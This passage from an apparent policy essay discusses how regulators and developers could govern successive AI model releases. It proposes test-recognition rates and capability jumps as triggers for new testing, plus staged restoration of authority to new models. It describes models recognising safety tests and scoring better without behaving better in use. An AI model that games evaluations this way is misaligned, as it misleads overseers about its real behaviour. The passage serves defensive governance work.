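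Such a plan would work less well for a new generation of models, because it has to specify the changes it covers and a developer can't list everything that a more capable model will be able to do. Reusing the same tests is also riskier than it is with a meal detector. Descriptions of the tests may end up in the next model's training data, which could make the tests easier to recognise. Scores could then improve with every release while behaviour in use stayed the same.

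A plan could allow for this by stating when it no longer applies, as the tuna rule does. Test recognition would be a good trigger. If a model's reasoning mentioned a test in 2% of runs when the regulator approved the plan, and its successor's did so in 50%, results from the old tests would no longer mean the same thing. The developer would then need more realistic tests before relying on the plan again. A sudden increase in capability could be another trigger, especially if the safety case relied on the model's inability to do something.

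The plan could also give each new version less authority than the version it replaces, and restore that authority in steps as evidence came in. At METR's rate of progress, if restoring full authority took 90 days, users would always have a fully trusted model with a time horizon at least 57% as long as the newest model's, provided that suitable models appeared often enough. With a one-year trial, that figure would fall to about 10%, and developers that skipped the trial would have a large commercial advantage.
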